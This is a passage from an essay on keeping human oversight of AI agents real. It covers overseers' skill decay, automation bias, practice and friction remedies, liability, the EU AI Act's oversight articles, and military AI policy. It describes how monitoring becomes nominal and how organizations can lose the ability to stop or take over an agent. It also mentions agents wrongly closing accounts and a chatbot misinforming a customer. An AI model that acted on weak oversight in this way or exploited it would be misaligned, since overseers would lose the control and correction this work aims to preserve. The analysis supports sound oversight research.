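Training in how to monitor the automation was patchy too. The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines, and only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors told the auditors they didn't know how to assess monitoring beyond listening for pilots' spoken confirmations. The aviation news outlet AIN (2016) reported that the auditors wanted the FAA to define measures airlines could use to train and evaluate pilots' monitoring.

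The audit is ten years old, so the FAA may know more now. A software company could easily repeat the FAA's mistake, for example by encouraging engineers to diagnose some faults without an agent but never recording whether they did. Tracking this should be much simpler for software than for airplanes, because the company can log every session that involves an agent.

Gan and Gan suggest combining three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how much practice people need to detect errors, not on a fixed number of hours. If engineers with two hours of practice a week find as many planted errors as those with six, the company can save the other four hours.

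### Giving people the task back for a while

Practice can also be built into ordinary work by having the machine hand a task back at intervals. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in 1996 with a flight simulation similar to the one in the 1993 experiment on complacency, in which an automatic system handled the engine gauges. For some participants, the experimenters switched the system off for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three 30-minute sessions, so these participants had to handle the gauges themselves.

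Before the switch, all the groups missed many of the automation's failures. Afterward, people who had briefly done the task by hand caught more failures than people who had not. The benefit also appeared when the experimenters returned the task only to participants who had been monitoring poorly, so a company might be able to assign manual work only to checkers who are missing failures.

This is good evidence that a short spell of manual work can restore attention, at least for the remaining 40 minutes of an experiment, but weak evidence that it can restore skill. People don't forget how to read an engine gauge in 40 minutes, so the participants had probably stopped looking and then started again. An engineer who hasn't diagnosed a payment failure in two years would need more than ten minutes of manual work to regain the skill.

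Working unaided part of the time may not be enough to maintain performance. In the second period of the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors did nearly half of their procedures without AI, yet their unaided detection rate was lower than before. The drop may have had other causes, but it is a reason not to assume that any mix of aided and unaided work is enough. The doctors also couldn't use planted polyps to learn what they had missed, whereas engineers could find out after each practice case.

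### Making people think before they see the answer

Another remedy changes when people see the machine's advice, without changing how much work they do by hand. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people make decisions about nutrition, most of them with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

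Taken together, these three designs made people follow wrong advice less often than showing them the advice with an explanation did, but they did not eliminate the problem. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses its tools by asking employees what they like could easily reject the ones that help most.

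The experiment addressed deference, not lost skill. Committing to an answer first makes people use the ability they have, so it won't help an engineer who no longer recognizes a double refund. But it could help a company identify such engineers. If engineers record their verdict on a change before seeing the program's, the company gets a rough score of their unaided ability from ordinary work, without a ten-hour test. Some scores may be too low, because people who know help is coming may not try as hard.

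#### Rotation and deliberate friction

Mitchell and colleagues propose a larger set of measures for people who oversee AI agents. People would rotate between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI, and would regularly do their underlying work unaided. Enforced breaks and shared shifts would limit how long anyone oversees an agent without rest.

Another proposal is to add deliberate friction, meaning extra mental work at important moments. Before approving a change to the refunds table, an engineer might have to state the assumption behind the approval, or choose among several options instead of accepting or rejecting one. Managers could watch for signs that people have stopped thinking, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. If someone misses a planted error, the company could give them a break, different work or more training.

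The proposals draw on earlier research, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them. Rotation has the best support, from the 1996 experiment, though that evidence is mostly about attention. Friction is more doubtful, because Skitka's "Verify" reminders made no difference, and a required text box might do no better once people learn to type "looks fine" in it. Friction also takes time, so it makes most sense for the few approvals that could cause serious harm.

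Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance. Review time is also a flawed target, because an engineer who knows the company measures it can leave the review window open while doing something else.

They also argue that better tools would not make all this unnecessary, because clearer explanations and logs help only people who still have the attention and knowledge to use them. Explanations can be wrong, or make people trust the machine too much.

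Some measures could work against each other. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants found rechecking straightforward answers boring and tiring, and some went back to grading everything themselves. One group wanted to remove the button for changing grades so that they wouldn't be tempted to use it.

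Removing the button would make their role as overseers clearer but take away practice at grading. Separate sessions might suit both aims better. For example, an engineer could oversee agents on most days and diagnose faults alone on Friday mornings. Faas and colleagues also suggest combining oversight with other tasks when it is too dull by itself. The workshops had only four groups, all working on the same kind of task, so they are more useful for spotting such conflicts than for settling them.

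### Who will pay for practice

The obvious objection is that organizations won't pay for this. If a company applied the reactor operators' minimum to ten engineers, their unaided work would take up about as much time as one full-time job. People work more slowly without the agent, and planting errors and checking the results takes more time. Managers would see these costs every week, but they would see the benefit only if the program failed, and they may have changed jobs by then.

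The objection is stronger when other people bear most of the harm. In another version of Gan and Gan's simulation, an organization with the intermediate checker bore only 30% of the harm from missed errors. It kept 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46, and found 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first failed. A payment company has a similar incentive to spend less on practice if its customers bear the losses from wrong refunds.

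Full liability would correct that incentive, but a company might still not keep much skill. In the main simulation, the organization that stopped all routine practice was already paying for every error. To guarantee a minimum level of skill during failures, someone has to require it, as nuclear regulators do. The FAA's experience suggests that encouraging skill without measuring it is a poor substitute.

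The minimum need not be very expensive, at least in the simulation. Requiring the organization with the best checker to be able to find half of all errors at any time raised its total cost, including the harm from errors, by about 15%. That total was still about a third lower than for the organization with the intermediate checker, which met the same minimum without being required to. The organization with the best checker could therefore spend part of what it gained from that checker on keeping its people skilled. Real costs could be very different, since every number in the simulation is illustrative.

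Companies can also reduce the extra work by using audits they already have to do. Suppose an engineer audits 59 finished jobs a month and judges ten of them before seeing the program's results, with one or two planted errors among the ten. This adds little beyond the time lost by working unaided. Over a year, each engineer would judge 120 cases unaided, and the company could pool the results of ten engineers to get 1,200. It would then have some idea of whether its engineers could take over the checking. If they couldn't, it could plan to suspend refunds when the program fails.

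## Authority, responsibility and legal duties

Practice is worthwhile only while people can find errors that the agent and its automated checkers miss. Suppose people can no longer do this for one job. The payment company's agent closes the accounts of customers it suspects of refund fraud, and in tests it wrongly closes half as many accounts as the managers who used to decide.

Some arguments for keeping people in the job would still hold given that result. They concern who is entitled to decide, who answers for the harm, and whether people can still change or end the arrangement. They support keeping different oversight functions with humans, and a person whose role is only nominal satisfies some of these arguments better than others.

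### Who is entitled to decide

People can ask what right someone has to impose a serious loss on them. A judge's sentence is binding because the judge holds the office, so a program that predicted reoffending better than any judge still couldn't sentence anyone. Similarly, the company's customers agreed to terms that let it close their accounts, and the company gave that power to certain managers.

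People with authority routinely delegate it, including to machines. A speed camera can trigger a fine because legislators have already set the speed limit and the penalty for exceeding it. Delegation works well when a rule leaves little to judge, such as a rule to close any account that claims the same refund three times. It works less well when an agent weighs a customer's history and reaches a conclusion that no rule dictated.

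The argument is therefore a reason for humans to keep setting goals, where people with authority write the rule, and to keep authorizing actions in serious cases that the rule doesn't settle. It is not a reason to have a person read the agent's log.

A signature alone is sometimes enough. The British king signs every act of Parliament without deciding what is in it, and few people object, because Parliament has already decided. But if a manager approves 400 account closures a day at ten seconds each, nobody with authority has considered any of those customers.

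European law already treats some decisions as automated even when a person signs off on them. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The lender therefore can't necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee pass the score along.

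### Who answers for harm

If an AI agent closes a shop's account by mistake and the shop can't pay its staff that week, the owner will want an explanation and compensation. The agent has no money to pay compensation and no job to lose, so someone else has to answer for the mistake.

A company can be liable for whatever its agent does, so a person doesn't have to approve every closure for the company to be held responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a refund, even though no employee had approved the chatbot's answer. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

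Answering for harm depends much more on post-hoc audit, because the company can't explain the closure to the shop's owner without a record that somebody can interpret. It also depends on goal setting, since the people who chose the agent and set its limits often had the most control over what went wrong.

A nominal overseer can make matters worse by taking the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator's blame protects the system and the organizations behind it. One of her examples is the Air France 447 crash, where public attention focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had shaped their situation.

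Passi and Singh think users of AI agents risk ending up in this position. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users they were "always in control" because the agent would ask permission for important actions and they could interrupt it. If something goes wrong, the user seems to have allowed it, even if the permission request didn't show what they needed to know.

The Tempe crash is a harder case because the vehicle's operator had some power to prevent it. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged the operator the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family, but only the operator was prosecuted, even though Uber had removed other safeguards. Someone can therefore deserve part of the blame and still be held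 responsible for other people's failures.

Before a company makes a manager responsible for account closures, it could review the last ten wrongful closures and ask which ones the manager could have prevented, given the information on the screen and the time available. If the manager could have prevented two, the people who designed the process should answer for the other eight.

### Whether people can end the arrangement

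Even if the fraud agent is very accurate, the company might want to change what it does, for example because closing an account over a $20 claim seems too harsh. That is a change of goals, and the agent's accuracy is no reason against it. People therefore need to keep control of goal setting and takeover, which means being able to rewrite the agent's instructions, stop it, and do the work some other way.

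A company's authority over an AI agent is only nominal if the company can't do the work without it. Suppose a contract lets the company cancel the agent at any time, but the managers who used to investigate fraud have left and 3,000 suspicious claims arrive every day. Canceling the agent would mean paying all the claims or none of them. The company could test whether it has a real choice by handling a day's claims without the agent. Regular practice helps people catch errors and also keeps this choice open.

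It is sometimes better for an arrangement to be hard to change. Many countries make their central banks independent so that ministers can't cut interest rates just before an election. The company might likewise want to prevent a single manager from switching off fraud checks for a friend. These restrictions only make change slower or require more people to agree. A parliament can still amend the law that governs its central bank. The argument requires that some group of people can end the arrangement in reasonable time, but it allows strict rules about who those people are.

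### What an overseer needs in order to be effective

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, gives four conditions a person must meet to oversee a system in more than name. Passi and Singh also give four: the person must know what the system can and can't do, observe its actions, have control over its behavior, and intervene in time when it fails.

| Sterz and colleagues | Closest conditions in Passi and Singh | How it can be missing |
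|---|---|---|
| Causal power over the system and its effects | Control, intervention | Knight Capital's staff had no procedure for halting the trading system |
| Access to the relevant facts | Knowledge, observation | The Patriot crew had little to go on except the software's classification |
| Self-control | None | The operator in Tempe kept looking down toward her phone |
| Intentions that fit the role | None | A manager whose bonus depends on the release date approves every change |

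The two lists differ mainly because Passi and Singh concentrate on what builders and employers must provide, while Sterz and colleagues also consider the overseer's own state. An overseer with excellent tools could still be exhausted or have a reason to ignore problems.

An overseer needs all of these conditions. A button that reopens closed accounts gives the manager causal power, but it doesn't help if the manager sees only a fraud score of 87. Passi and Singh find that builders tend to emphasize intervention and neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did. They want employers to give overseers time, training, authority and expertise, along with access to records after an incident and an independent review.

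Neither list shows how much of each condition is enough, so the company still has to test how many wrongful closures its managers catch.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes several of these conditions legal duties, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and some that identify people by their faces. An agent that upgrades payment software is probably not high-risk, but one that screens the company's job applicants would be.

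Article 14 mainly concerns providers, the organizations that develop a system or have it developed. They must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what an overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| What the overseer must be able to do | Oversight function it serves |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Anomaly detection |
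| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Authorization, audit |
| Interpret its output correctly | Authorization, audit |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Authorization, takeover |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stopping |

The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias may achieve the least, since warning people about the bias did not eliminate it in Skitka's experiments. The requirement for a safe state is more useful because it makes the provider work out in advance what happens after someone presses the stop button. But the list does not require that anyone be able to take over the work once the system has stopped.

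Article 26 covers deployers, the organizations that use the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases. If they have reason to think the system poses a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them.

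A company that names an overworked junior employee as its overseer would probably break this rule, because the person would lack authority and support. It is harder to judge whether a company complies if it gives a competent manager five minutes to review 200 applications, because the law doesn't set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that the manager has to catch.

#### Two people to confirm a match

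The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person. It also allows one of the two people to be the system's operator.

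The second person helps less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. If their errors are unrelated, they will both confirm only 4% of false matches. But if one false match in ten looks so convincing that everyone confirms it, and each person's overall error rate is still 20%, they will both confirm about 11%. For two people who see the same pair of blurry photographs, the rate may well be closer to 11% than to 4%.

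The rule also exempts police, migration, border and asylum uses if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these uses could lead to an arrest or deportation.

Another part of Article 26 protects entitlement more directly. Police who use AI to search recorded footage for a particular suspect generally need permission, within 48 hours at the latest, from a court or another authority whose decision is binding. If the authority refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the linked data. A judge's role here is to decide whether the police may search at all, so the judge is needed even if the software is better at recognizing faces.

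#### What applies in December 2026

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. Both were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

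Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterward, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. AI agents may soon lose this exemption if their developers replace the underlying model every few months, because a regulator could reasonably call that a significant change.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the Act's bans on certain practices, its transparency rules and its duties for providers of general-purpose models apply in December 2026. Companies must also support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the July amendments they no longer have to guarantee a particular level. For another year, therefore, the AI Act does not require a European company with a hiring agent to give the agent a competent overseer. Article 22 of the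 GDPR doesn't depend on these dates, so it may still restrict what the company can leave to the agent.

### Making institutions justify the overseer

Once the duties apply, companies may meet them by assigning overseers who can't do the job. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but give little attention to whether they realistically can.

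The researcher Ben Green made a similar criticism of governments in 2022, after reviewing 41 policies that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Some policies restricted decisions made solely by a machine. Others emphasized that officials could overrule the algorithm, or required their involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded from the research that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and then blame the official who used it.

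He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Suppose a welfare office wants software to flag fraudulent claims and plans to have caseworkers check every flag. Under Green's proposal, the office could first test the caseworkers on 300 old claims, including 60 that the software had wrongly flagged. If they caught only 15 of those 60 errors, the office couldn't present their review as the safeguard. It would have to find a better one or give up the software.

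This would be slow and expensive, and an agency could design an easy test. It would also hold the new system to a higher standard than many offices meet today, since few of them know how many mistakes their caseworkers make without software. But a welfare office can cut off someone's income, and the claimant can't switch to another agency, so it seems fair to ask for evidence first.

Green's test concerns performance, so it can't show whether authority is a reason to give a person the role. Even if caseworkers miss most of the software's mistakes, a claimant may be entitled to have an official decide the claim and give reasons. In that case, the office should keep the official but stop counting them as protection against errors.

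### Weapons and the decision to kill

Authority matters most when the decision is whether to kill someone. Nobody can undo a death or compensate the victim, and the laws of war hold commanders responsible for judging whether an attack is lawful. Many people would want a human to make that judgment even if software identified targets more accurately.

A serious objection to requiring a person to approve each shot is that it would lead to more civilian deaths if automated weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. For some missile defenses, approval could also come too late. These objections are much weaker against requiring a commander to decide where, when and against what kind of target a weapon may be used.

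US policy roughly follows this division. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person's approval for each attack. A weapon must stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include some defenses against sudden attacks on bases and ships.

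In the terms used for AI agents, this relies on human goal setting, supported by testing and review, and leaves open whether a human must authorize each attack. How much control humans keep depends largely on what counts as "appropriate". A commander who lets a weapon attack radar stations within ten square kilometers for an hour has made a fairly specific decision, but one who sets the limits at a whole country and a month leaves most of the important decisions to the weapon.

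#### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024, after meeting in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such decisions are rare enough that requiring human approval would not cause approval fatigue.

A president could make the decision to launch nuclear weapons but control it in name only. If the president has a few minutes and the only evidence is a machine's warning, that warning does much to determine the decision. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of incoming American missiles to be false, partly because it showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to involve many more. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review addressed this problem by promising to keep a human involved in actions critical to both informing and carrying out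 the president's decision.

#### After the November 2026 talks

After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US side described a much broader understanding. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a narrower limit from the same remarks, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

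These promises differ. "Involved" could describe a person who has thirty seconds to veto an attack, or arguably one who only learns of it afterward. "Major" could leave smaller attacks to the machine.

China's account of the November talks was more general. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", without limiting this to weapons. Xi had raised the same theme in the September talks and also proposed preventing the misuse of AI together, according to China's account as described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Trump, meanwhile, rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

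Voice of America reported that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The nuclear statement of 2024 covers far less, but both governments published it, so each can hold the other to its wording. Checking compliance with either would be difficult, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't.

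### Should the law require approval?

For ordinary AI agents, the dispute is about whether the law should prescribe particular forms of oversight. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that it should not, at least for now. The company said that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants policymakers to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

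Its usage data offers some support. People had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The experiment in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands is stronger evidence that frequent approval gives little protection.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to oppose mandatory approval of every action, which would remove much of what its customers pay for. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) promotes the productivity gains that agents bring those customers, while acknowledging that less oversight leaves more room for mistakes. The argument against mandatory approval could still be right, but most of the evidence for it comes from Anthropic and from software development. The company notes that software is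 unusually easy to test and review, and that supervision may develop differently where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

One argument for firm duties is that the people an agent harms, such as a customer who loses an account or an applicant it rejects, didn't choose the agent and can't adjust its settings. Passi and Singh add that the market tends to reward agents that finish work without interruption over agents whose work people can inspect. Specific rules are also easier to enforce than vague ones. An inspector can quickly check whether two people confirmed a match, whereas almost any company could claim that its staff were "in a position" to intervene. An employee who wants to pause an agent against a manager's wishes also has a stronger case if the law requires the pause.

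Article 14 of the AI Act requires much the same ability to monitor and intervene that Anthropic recommends, and the Act doesn't require human approval of every action. The two sides differ on how much of this the law should make compulsory, and how soon.

It seems reasonable to require a person's approval for a short list of decisions that people are entitled to have a human make, such as identifying a suspect, cutting off a person's income or using lethal force. For other work, the law could specify the results and let the company choose the method. For example, a company might have to show that its overseers catch a certain share of planted errors and can stop the agent within a minute. The regulator or another outside party would have to choose the errors, because a company that writes its own test has an incentive to make it easy.
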